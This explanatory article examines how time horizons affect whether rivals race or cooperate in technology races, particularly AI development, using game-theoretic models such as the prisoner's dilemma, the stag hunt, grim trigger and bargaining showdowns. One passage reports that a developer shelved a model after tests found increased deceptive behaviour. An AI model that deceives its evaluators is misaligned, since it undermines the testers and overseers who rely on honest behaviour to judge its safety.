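# Time Horizons and the Choice Between Racing and Cooperating in Technology Races

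## What is a technology race, and what does "time horizon" mean in one?

A technology race is a contest to develop a technology first. The contestants may be firms, laboratories or governments, and the winner gains something the others do not, such as a patent, a market, a military advantage or the honour of being first. Going faster raises a contestant's chance of winning but usually requires a sacrifice, most often of safety or money. Economists and political scientists study these races largely because rivals can find no way to slow down even when they would all be better off doing so together.

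The American and Soviet race to the Moon shows that haste can cause both deaths and delays. In January 1967 three American astronauts died in a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Three months later the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. Soviet managers had put him aboard although every uncrewed test of the craft had run into serious trouble. After these accidents, both programmes flew no crews for at least a year and a half.

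Companies in the United States and China are now racing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). They can move faster by doing less alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race shortens the time available for this work, draws people and money away from it, and encourages secrecy. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, used to promise that it would stop training a model past a given threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped that pledge, and an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reserved a similar freedom in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.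 It may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks have changed, announcing the adjustment and checking that it adds no meaningful risk of severe harm.

Developers also give up speed for safety. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, due out in October 2026, after tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Two months later, Anthropic put off pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, for its next model until at least January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) attributed the delay to safety and security concerns.

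To cooperate in a race is to develop more slowly or more safely than one could, on the understanding that rivals will do the same. In one form of cooperation, called pacing, rivals advance capability no faster than safety work can keep up. The heads of several AI companies called for pacing in 2026. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes one obstacle: a firm may keep racing because it expects its competitors to go on at full speed even if it holds back. Players in role-playing exercises seem to reason the same way. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a game in which people play governments and AI companies. The companies generally ended up racing, and they stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. This evidence is suggestive at best,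 because it rests on the recollections of the three people who ran the sessions.

### The payoff table

Game theorists use a small table to model the worry that a rival will press ahead. Two labs each choose once whether to cooperate or race, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| | Lab B cooperates | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
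| **Lab A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these numbers in computer tournaments around 1980, and they have become conventional. A lab that races while its rival holds back gets 5, the temptation payoff, and the exploited rival gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because neither has gained a lead and both have sacrificed safety trying to get one.

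Suppose Lab A expects Lab B to cooperate. A gets 5 by racing and 3 by cooperating, so it races. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by cooperating, so it still races. Lab B reasons the same way, so each lab gets 1 when both could have had 3.

A game is a prisoner's dilemma when its payoffs rank, from highest to lowest, as temptation, mutual cooperation, mutual defection (in a race, both sides racing), and the exploited payoff. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows, each lab needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to hold. Trust does not help, because a lab gains 2 by racing if it is certain its rival will hold back, but only 1 if it expects its rival to race.

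Now change one number, and let the temptation fall from 5 to 2.

| | Lab B cooperates | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Lab A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can leave and catch a hare alone. A lab that expects the other to cooperate now does better by cooperating (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), and a lab that expects the other to race still does better by racing (1 rather than 0). Mutual cooperation and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both labs prefer mutual cooperation.

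Which one they reach depends on what they believe about each other. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when *q* is above one half. With a temptation of 2.5, *q* would have to exceed two thirds, and as the temptation nears 3, the required *q* approaches 1. Above 3, racing is better whatever *q* is, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

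The difference matters for policy because assuring each side that the other is holding back is enough for cooperation in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires changing the payoffs or attaching later consequences to today's choice.

News reports usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) does so on the grounds that any lab or country that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. But whoever slows alone gets 0 in both tables. The two games differ in what a lab would do if it were sure that its rival had slowed. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told reporters in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). His reasoning would also fit a stag hunt in which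 one hunter distrusts the other.

A temptation of 2 is plausible for a lab that thinks rushing to win might cause a disaster that harms the winner too. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic also don't fit well with a game in which racing is always the better choice, although waiting a few months may have put them at little disadvantage.

### A model with no time in it

Real developers choose how much safety to give up, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1,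 a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, ranging from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won without it, which happens with probability 1/*n* if there are *n* equal teams. The gain and loss are equal when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or total safety if that figure is above 1.

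With μ = 1, two teams at full enmity each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is one half. With five such teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance of disaster is four fifths. Two teams with half the enmity take no risk. For the two teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if each learns its own capability or if both capabilities become public.

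The model explains a good deal about why rivals skimp on safety, but it does not include time. Teams choose once, and their scores determine the winner. Armstrong and colleagues mention that a dynamic process could replace the jump straight to equilibrium, and Fudenberg and Koh list the model among static games with once-and-for-all decisions. The payoff tables are also static. In such games, a team cannot hold back this year so that a rival will keep holding back next year, and it cannot catch a rival cheating partway through. The games also don't distinguish between a prize two years away and one twenty years away.

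### Four quantities under one name

Once a race does take time, four quantities enter it, and people call all of them the "time horizon".

Patience is how much an actor cares about later payoffs compared with present ones. Economists measure it with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 equal to today's value of a payoff of 1 due one period later. With a yearly factor of 0.95, a prize of 100 due in ten years is worth about 60 now, and with a factor of 0.7 it is worth less than 3. The discount rate expresses the same thing as a yearly percentage (a factor of 0.95 is a rate of about 5%), so a patient actor has a high factor and a low rate. A government that weighs its citizens' welfare in fifty years almost as heavily as their welfare today is patient, even if it expects the decisive technology within three years.

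How long a rivalry is likely to last depends on the continuation probability, the chance that the same rivals will still face each other in the next period. Two national aircraft makers can expect to compete for decades even if their chief executives care about little beyond the next annual bonus.

Patience and the chance of continuation are easy to confuse because they can affect the value of future payoffs in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash observed in the early 1950s that a game with a fixed chance of ending at each stage is equivalent to one with a fixed rate of interest on payoffs. An actor with a discount factor of 0.9 who sees an 80% chance of another round values a payoff in that round at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of its face value. A perfectly patient actor who sees a 72% chance of another round values it the same. The equivalence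 holds only if payoffs stop when the game does, and in a race they may not. A winning firm can benefit from the prize long after the rivalry ends, so a short rivalry does not necessarily reduce the prize's value to the firm, whereas impatience always does.

The expected arrival time is how long an actor thinks it will be until the decisive technology exists. AI researchers call this a person's "timeline". It is a belief about the world, and two people with the same values can have very different timelines. The founder of a start-up with eighteen months of cash may think the technology is thirty years away, and so expect the firm to be out of the race long before anyone wins it.

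The response window is the time a party keeping to an agreement has to notice and answer a rival's secret advance before that advance becomes decisive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, and a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before the other can respond. The window depends on inspection, secrecy and the speed of the technology, and very little on the parties' character. A state whose satellites would reveal a rival's test site a year before the first test has a comfortable window, even if it expects the weapon within two years.

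An actor's subjective time horizon is how far ahead expected consequences still affect its choice. It depends on how much the actor discounts the future and on its beliefs about the future. AI researchers also use "time horizon" for an unrelated benchmark measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system can finish with a given reliability.

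### The common belief

Many people who write about technology races hold that long horizons favour cooperation and short ones favour racing. One reason comes from the theory of repeated play, in which the prospect of future dealings gives rivals a reason to cooperate now. Another is that rivals may act differently once they think the technology is within reach. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) considers the point at which one large, well-funded sprint, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. States have good reasons to cooperate while that point is distant. Once they think it has come, each may reason that if it can sprint, so can the other side, and start at once even if unsure of success, so restraint in the early years is weak evidence of restraint later.

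Both lines of reasoning are plausible, but they are about different quantities. The first assumes that actors care about future rounds and expect them to happen. The second would apply even to perfectly patient governments that expected to be neighbours for centuries, provided they thought the prize was close. The common belief therefore gives two opposite predictions for a patient government that expects the technology in three years. The effect of patience itself is uncertain, because patience raises the present value of both the prize for winning and the rival's future retaliation.

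## How can the prospect of future dealings make rivals cooperate?

A lab in a one-off prisoner's dilemma does better by racing because it never meets its rival again. If the two labs face the same choice every year, Lab B can answer a betrayal by racing in every later year, so Lab A has to weigh one very good year against a long run of poor ones. Axelrod wrote in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that the future can "cast a shadow back upon the present", and political scientists now call this effect the shadow of the future.

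### The grim-trigger condition

Let T be the payoff for temptation (5 in the first payoff table), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual racing (1) and S for being exploited (0), and let δ be the yearly discount factor. Suppose Lab B plays grim trigger, cooperating until Lab A races once and then racing forever.

If A cooperates every year, it gets R every year, a stream with present value V. Next year A will face the same stream, so V = R + δV, which gives V = R/(1 − δ).

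If A races this year, it gets T once. B races from then on, A's best reply is to race too, and A gets P in every later year. By the same reasoning, this path is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). So A does at least as well by cooperating if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP,

and moving the terms in δ to one side gives

δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

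With the payoffs in the table, the threshold discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, cooperating and racing are both worth 6 to A. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and racing 14. At 0.3, cooperating is worth 4.3 and racing 5.4, so A races.

A cannot improve on this by cooperating for a while and racing later, because the comparison is the same every year. B's threat is also believable, since a lab that stopped racing while the other continued would get 0 instead of 1. No other threat would work at a lower discount factor, because A can always get at least 1 by racing, whatever B does. One half is therefore the lowest discount factor at which both labs can cooperate every year.

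Milder strategies sustain cooperation only if rivals are more patient. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move, won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, the second against more than sixty entries. But a lab facing tit for tat can race and cooperate in alternate years, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That stream is worth 5/(1 − δ²), and steady cooperation is worth at least as much only if δ is at least two thirds. Under grim trigger, though, a single misunderstanding ends cooperation for good.

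The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 4, a discount factor of one third is enough. If instead mutual racing pays 2 rather than 1, the labs need a discount factor of two thirds. Two pairs of equally patient governments can therefore behave differently, and the pair that fears an all-out race more is more likely to avoid one.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

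Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that patience makes possible. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. It applies to any pair of average payoffs that the two sides could produce between them and that gives each side more than the worst its rival could force on it. If both sides are patient enough, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game yields that pair. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version for players who discount the future, in which players also have reason to carry out the punishments.

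In the payoff table each lab can always secure 1, so the theorem covers many arrangements besides the one in which both get 3. The labs could take turns racing and average about 2.5 each. Or A could race one year in four while B always holds back, which would give A an average of about 3.5 and B about 2.25. B would accept this if the alternative were permanent racing.

Racing every year is also an equilibrium, no matter how patient the labs are. If B will race whatever A does, A can only lose by holding back. Axelrod makes the same point in his first formal proposition, that when the future matters enough, no strategy is best against every rival. So a long horizon makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma but does not guarantee it, and two patient rivals who expect each other to race can do so indefinitely.

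### Impatience and the chance of an ending

When the rivalry may end, the δ in the grim-trigger condition is the yearly discount factor times the probability that the rivalry continues another year.

A government with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 that sees a 10% chance each year that the rivalry will end has an effective factor of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, well above the one half needed for cooperation. Cooperating is worth 20.7 to it and racing 10.9, so it cooperates. If it instead sees a 50% chance each year, its effective factor is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Cooperating is then worth 5.7 and racing 5.9, so it races. It cares about the future as much as before, but it expects the rivalry to end sooner, which leaves its rival less time to punish or reward it. Cooperating and racing are worth the same when the yearly chance of an ending is about 47%.

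A much less patient government, with a yearly discount factor of 0.6, could cooperate if it were sure the rivalry would last. An actor's patience alone is therefore not enough to predict what it will do.

Axelrod argues that stable cooperation requires a good chance of meeting again, though that alone is not enough. His example is the US Congress, where members trade favours and votes. Turnover at each two-yearly election fell from about 40% in the first forty years of the republic to about 20% or less by the time he wrote. If members leave independently of one another, the chance that any two of them will both return rose from about 36% to about 64% or more.

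These calculations assume that the end of the rivalry merely stops the payoffs, as a bankruptcy might. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that the arrival of AGI would end the game by awarding the prize, a feature the standard repeated game leaves out.

### A known last round

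Suppose instead that both labs know the rivalry will last exactly ten years. In year ten, neither lab can be punished later for racing, so both race. In year nine, both know they will race in year ten whatever happens, so cooperating brings no future benefit and they race that year too. The same argument applies to every earlier year, so the labs race from year one. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

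The average length of a rivalry has little effect on whether the rivals can cooperate. Two perfectly patient labs could cooperate throughout a rivalry that has a 10% chance of ending after each year, because their effective discount factor would be 0.9. That rivalry lasts ten years on average, but if it had a fixed end after ten years, the same labs would race from the start.

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, thought this unravelling was of limited importance in international relations because governments seldom know which round will be the last. That is a fair reply for states that expect to deal with each other indefinitely, but it is weaker when both sides can see the end coming, as when one firm is about to run out of money. The unravelling also requires the one-round game to be a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in the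 last round, so cooperation need not unravel.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the unravelling depends on common knowledge that both labs calculate in this way. Each lab must know that the other does, must know that the other knows this about it, and so on without end. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, examined what happens when there is slight doubt about this, as when Lab B thinks there is a probability *q*, perhaps only a few per cent, that Lab A simply plays tit for tat instead of calculating.

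Suppose that A is calculating. If A races, B learns this, backward induction applies to all the remaining years, and both race to the end. If A imitates tit for tat, B stays unsure and has a reason to keep cooperating. B can cooperate until A first races, and race from then on. If A really does play tit for tat, this earns B 2 more than mutual racing in each of the *n* remaining years. If A is only pretending, B loses at most 1 compared with mutual racing, in the year A first races. So on average B gains at least 2*qn* − 1. With a hundred years left and a 5% chance that A really plays tit for tat, that is at least 9. To keep a long run of cooperation going, A gives up one year's gain from racing while B cooperates, and races only near the end.

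Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone races has an upper limit, which depends on the size of the doubt and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here, and setting aside equilibria that both labs could improve on, neither lab races while more than about 6/*q* + 3 rounds remain. That is 63 rounds for a 10% doubt and 15 for a 50% doubt. For labs that decide once a year, a limit of 63 rounds guarantees no cooperation unless the game lasts more than 63 years. However, Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose. In one case, their limit is ten rounds, but racing would occur only in the last.

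Even slight doubt can be enough to sustain cooperation. B may know for certain that A is calculating, and cooperation can still last until near the end, provided A is not sure that B knows. B then acts as if it were deceived because it benefits from doing so. Abraham Neyman showed in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to allow cooperation.

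But whether doubt leads to cooperation depends on what the players suspect about each other. In a second model, Kreps and colleagues let each player suspect that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, as players in a stag hunt do. Cooperation is then possible but not guaranteed, and if only one player has this suspicion, both race throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a theorist can obtain any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing which kind of irrationality the players suspect. So neither a fixed end date nor uncertainty about each other settles whether rivals will race.

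### The risk of cooperating first

A pair of labs with an effective factor of 0.55 passes the grim-trigger test. But the test assumes Lab A is certain that Lab B will cooperate until provoked. If B might race from the start, A has to consider what it would lose by being the only one to hold back.

Suppose that A thinks B will play grim trigger with probability *q* and will otherwise race every year, and that A is choosing between the same two strategies. If B turns out to be playing grim trigger, A gains by having cooperated, and the gain is R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ). If B always races, A loses P − S, because it is exploited for one year and then races like B. At even odds, cooperating is the better choice if

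R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ) ≥ P − S.

Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting terms as before gives

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

With the payoffs in the table, this is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger. The next table shows the confidence A needs at other effective discount factors.

| Effective discount factor | A's gain from cooperating if B plays grim trigger | A's loss from cooperating if B always races | Probability of grim trigger at which A should cooperate |
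|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 0.4 | 1 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 1 | 27% |
| 0.855 | 9.8 | 1 | 9% |

When the effective discount factor is above one half, the choice between the two strategies is a stag hunt. The more patient the rivals are, or the more likely their rivalry is to continue, the less trust they need to cooperate. A government with an effective discount factor of 0.855 should take the chance on cooperating even if it thinks its rival is probably hostile.

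One equilibrium risk-dominates another if it is the better bet for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to play either one. In *Prisoners’ other Dilemma*, Blonski and Spagnolo (2015) developed a related measure of how risky cooperation is compared with the safe course of always racing. Their measure leads to the same critical discount factor that Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) had derived from axioms in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. That factor is always above the grim-trigger threshold, and it predicted behaviour well in the 2011 paper's laboratory test. Spagnolo and Blonski (2001) had found that in many cases cooperation is an equilibrium but is not risk-dominant, including collusion between two firms in a standard model of competition over output.

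The exploited payoff S does not appear in the grim-trigger condition, but it strongly affects the risk-dominance threshold. If a government thinks falling behind would be a calamity, so that S is −5 instead of 0, the grim-trigger threshold stays at 0.5 while the risk-dominance threshold rises to 0.8. Rivals who are terrified of being left behind can thus fail to cooperate even though both are patient and would keep a bargain once it was under way. Anything that cushions the loser, such as a promise to share the technology, would lower the risk-dominance threshold without changing the grim-trigger threshold. Talking beforehand may also change the calculation. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives another critical discount factor for players who can communicate before they choose.

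### From repeated games to arms races

Axelrod illustrates the shadow of the future with the trenches of the First World War. Soldiers often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the soldiers opposite did the same, even though this meant disobeying their own commanders. Axelrod attributes this to the static front, where the same small units faced each other for long periods. The men did not need to like or trust one another to cooperate.

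In the 1980s a group of political scientists applied the idea to relations between states, including arms races. Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, explain cooperation in world politics largely by how far states' interests overlap, the shadow of the future and the number of players. They add that reciprocity works only in a suitable setting, which includes the institutions in which states negotiate and the other issues tied to the dispute. Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compared unilateral action, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation as ways to calm arms races that arise from different preferences.

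Oye gave three conditions for applying the theory of repeated games to relations between states. The states must expect to go on dealing with each other, which they nearly always do. They must not discount the future too heavily. The payoffs must also stay much the same from one round to the next, a condition Oye called "quite restrictive". A surprise attack violates this last condition because it changes what both sides can do afterwards. He thought military budgets come close to meeting it, since one year's increase or cut leaves the next year's choice about the same.

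Oye also pointed out that repetition can make matters worse in the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and both do worst if neither does. A driver who expects to play many times has a reason not to swerve now, because a reputation for refusing could make the rival swerve in later games. A lab is in a similar position if mutual racing is so destructive that it would rather hold back while its rival races than race too. Expecting a long future with the same rival then gives the lab a reason to refuse to back down. Oye thought that a credible policy of responding in kind could offset this effect. Governments may find such a policy hard to carry out, though, because arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled its own.

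The most serious objection to this reasoning is that weapons accumulate. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, argues that a repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out both the accumulation of arms and the option of attacking, which change the game from one period to the next. The grim-trigger condition assumes that after a betrayal the two sides race on equal terms and get 1 each. If a year of cheating instead gives Lab A a lasting lead, so that it gets 2 in every later year while both race, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If A gets 3 or more in each of those years, it prefers to cheat however patient it is. The objection applies at least as strongly to technology as to weapons, since a lab cannot unlearn what it discovered while cheating. The repeated game is a better guide to conduct with less lasting effects, such as how thoroughly a lab tests each product before releasing it.

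In Fearon's own model, two states decide in each period whether to build a unit of arms and whether to attack. Arms never wear out, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many as the defender. The states stop building once neither could gain a winning advantage by secretly adding one more unit, which happens when each has the first whole number of units above 1/(*m* − 1). They stop at one unit each if *m* is 3, two if it is 2, and three if it is 1.5. As *m* approaches 1, the stopping point rises without limit.

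The states in Fearon's model stop building arms without any threat to punish cheating, because he considers only strategies that depend on current stocks of arms, not on who cheated earlier. His result therefore does not prove that such threats are useless when arms accumulate. But patience plays a different role in his model. A state pays for a weapon now and benefits in later periods, through either conquest or safety from it, so states build up to the stable level only if they are patient enough for that benefit to be worth the price.

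## When does caring about the future make racing more attractive?

Patience helps rivals cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because it gives the threat of later punishment more weight. But it also gives more weight to lasting gains, such as a better share of a bargain, a monopoly or a permanent military lead, so a patient actor will sacrifice more now to get them.

### Holding out for better terms

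Rivals who want to stop racing must first agree on the terms. Two governments might cap their arsenals at equal levels, or at levels that keep the current leader ahead. Both may prefer either deal to an open race and still disagree about which to sign. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that almost every attempt at cooperation between states begins with a bargaining problem like this. The problem of cheating, which the repeated prisoner's dilemma describes, comes afterwards.

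In Fearon's model, only two deals are possible. Each state holds out for the one it prefers, and both are worse off without an agreement until one gives in. After that, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under grim trigger. A state that outlasts its rival gets its preferred deal every year from then on. If that deal is worth 1 more per year than the other and the discount rate is *r*, the gain is worth 1/*r* today, which is 10 at a rate of 10% and 50 at 2%.

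Suppose, as in one of Fearon's examples, that having no agreement costs each state 5 a year, the worse deal pays 0 a year and the better deal pays 1. A state that holds out loses 5 a year compared with giving in. It will hold out only if the rate at which its rival gives in, multiplied by the value of getting the better deal instead of the worse one, is at least 5, and in equilibrium it is exactly 5. At a discount rate of 10%, the better deal is worth 10 more than the worse one, so each state gives in at a rate of 0.5 a year and the stalemate lasts one year on average. At 2%, the difference is worth 50, so each state gives in at a rate of 0.1 a year and the average stalemate lasts five years. These are the slowest equilibria, and in others one side may concede at the outset.

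The longer stalemate leaves patient states no worse off by their own valuation, because they also mind waiting less. At either discount rate, each state expects to do as well as if it had accepted the worse deal on the first day. But the race lasts five times as long when states are patient, which matters to anyone it endangers.

A long horizon makes an agreement enforceable, but it also gives each side a reason to delay it. Impatience does not solve this problem, because states that care too little about the future would cheat on either deal and so have no reason to bargain seriously.

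Fearon thinks this explains the early Cold War better than a repeated prisoner's dilemma does. The United States and the Soviet Union expected to face each other for a long time, yet they kept arming. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He argued that the United States should keep its advantage in the meantime. This reasoning makes sense if he expected the other side to give in first. A rival explanation is that the Soviets refused to admit inspectors. Fearon accepts that this prevented some serious bargaining, but he cites evidence that most American officials preferred an arms build-up anyway.

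The model's weakest assumption is that there are only two deals. In the standard bargaining models, states that can propose any compromise and know each other's costs agree at once, however patient they are. If they are unsure of those costs, some equilibria involve long delays and others do not. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer here, and that he had no good way to measure leaders' discount rates. He therefore shows that patience can prolong a race, but not how often it does.

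### One showdown to end the rivalry

Patience can also make a rival want to win outright. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) model conflict over time and find that rivals waste more when they value the future more and when conflict is more effective. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) apply similar reasoning to war in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*. Both sides would save money by settling today, but a side that does better today will also do better tomorrow, so settling means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage. War can therefore break out between well-informed, rational rivals.

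*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) uses a simple model that makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose two rivals split a prize of 10 evenly every period. Neither trusts the other to disarm, so each spends 2 on arms and keeps 3. Either can force a showdown, which each has an even chance of winning. It destroys 8 of that period's 10, and the winner takes the remaining 2. From the next period on, the winner gets all 10 and needs no arms, because the loser can never challenge it again.

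On average, a showdown pays each side 1 − 2 = −1 now and 5 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, peaceful rivalry is worth 3/(1 − δ) and the showdown is worth −1 + 5δ/(1 − δ). The showdown is better if

−1 + 5δ/(1 − δ) > 3/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives −1 + δ + 5δ > 3, or δ > 2/3.

When rivals are impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, peace is worth 6 and the showdown 4, so they live in an uneasy peace. Raising the discount factor to 0.9 makes peace worth 30 and the showdown 44, so more patient rivals fight.

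The whole gain from fighting comes from no longer having to arm, because each side averages 5 a period before arms spending whether it shares the prize or gambles for it. Compared with peace, a showdown lowers each side's average payoff by 4 now and raises it by 2 in every later period. If the rivals could bind themselves to disarm, each would get 5 a period, which is better than a showdown at any discount factor. McBride and Skaperdas therefore stress two conditions for their result: rivals cannot make enforceable long-term agreements about arms, and a fight changes their future strength more than a settlement does.

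Patience also raises what each side spends on arms to keep the peace. Suppose each side chooses how much to arm, and its chance of winning a showdown equals its share of total arms. Each then spends a quarter of what the winner would get. At a discount factor of 0.5, winning is worth 12, so each side spends 3 a period. At two thirds, winning is worth 22 and each side spends 5.5, more than the 5 it gets from sharing. As a result, the discount factor above which they fight falls from 0.67 to about 0.54. Skaperdas (2006) found the same pattern in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, in a model where war permanently damages the prize.

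He suggests that such calculations help explain why the Allies pressed on to total victory in the Second World War even though they knew how weak Germany and Japan had become. They wanted to rule out any comeback, and they were competing with each other for position after the war. This reading is plausible, but hatred or distrust of the enemy could have led to the same decision.

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model on 72 students. Each pair could split a prize or toss for it, and the pairing then continued with a known probability. Splitting paid each student 20 a round. Tossing paid an average of 5 in the first round and 50 in each later round, so tossing was better if the chance of another round was above one third. The students tossed much more often when that chance was 50% or 75% than when it was zero, and 39 of the 72 tossed more at both of the higher probabilities than at zero.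 A split was binding for the rest of the pairing and the cost of arming was fixed, so the experiment shows that people respond to the payoffs, but not whether patient rivals would find a way to disarm if they could.

Rivals may also fight because one of them expects to grow weaker. The side that will become stronger might promise to share fairly later, but nothing will hold it to that promise. The declining side loses more by waiting if it cares more about later periods or thinks they are more likely to occur. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested this in the laboratory with a game in which bargaining strength shifts between the players. A higher chance of further rounds led to more costly breakdowns, especially after people had gained experience. In a technology race, the declining side would be a country that leads today and expects a rival to overtake it.

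### The prize in a patent race

Patience can raise the stakes in the same way when firms race for a patent, even though they usually destroy nothing. An invention that earns its owner *v* a year forever is worth *v*/*r* today, where *r* is the discount rate. Halving the discount rate doubles the value of the prize, which justifies spending more to win it. The table shows how much this depends on how long the earnings last.

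| How long a prize of 1 a year lasts | Value today at a 10% rate | Value today at a 5% rate | Value today at a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 20 years | 8.6 | 12.6 | 16.5 |
| For ever | 10 | 20 | 50 |

A very patient firm values a permanent monopoly at five times what an impatient one does, but the two value a two-year lead almost equally.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces models of technology races back to Loury (1979) and Lee and Wilde (1980), who related the number of competitors to the speed of research in models where each firm makes a single investment choice. Reinganum (1982) let firms commit to spending that varies over time.

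Patience can greatly increase spending in a race if the winner's earnings last, but it can slightly reduce spending if the prize is a lump sum. Suppose two firms each pay a yearly sum until one succeeds, and a firm must quadruple that sum to double its yearly chance of success. Suppose also that at a discount rate of 10%, each firm spends enough for a 12% chance. If the winner's earnings last forever, cutting the rate to 5% makes each firm spend about three times as much. If the prize is instead a lump sum of the same size at both rates, each firm spends about a tenth less, because a patient firm loses less by waiting.

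A bigger prize does not always make firms race harder, because they may adjust their effort to each other's progress. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) studied races of this kind. A laggard may give up because the leader has less left to do and can respond to any extra effort, and the leader can then slow down. Two patient firms may therefore race hard for a permanent monopoly when they are level, but hardly race at all when one is well ahead. A laggard has more reason to stay in if a single breakthrough could carry it past the leader.

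### Whether a lead lasts

Patience can sustain cooperation under the folk theorem but makes racing more attractive in the showdown model. The folk theorem assumes that a betrayed player can always punish the betrayer later, whereas the loser in the showdown model is eliminated and cannot punish anyone.

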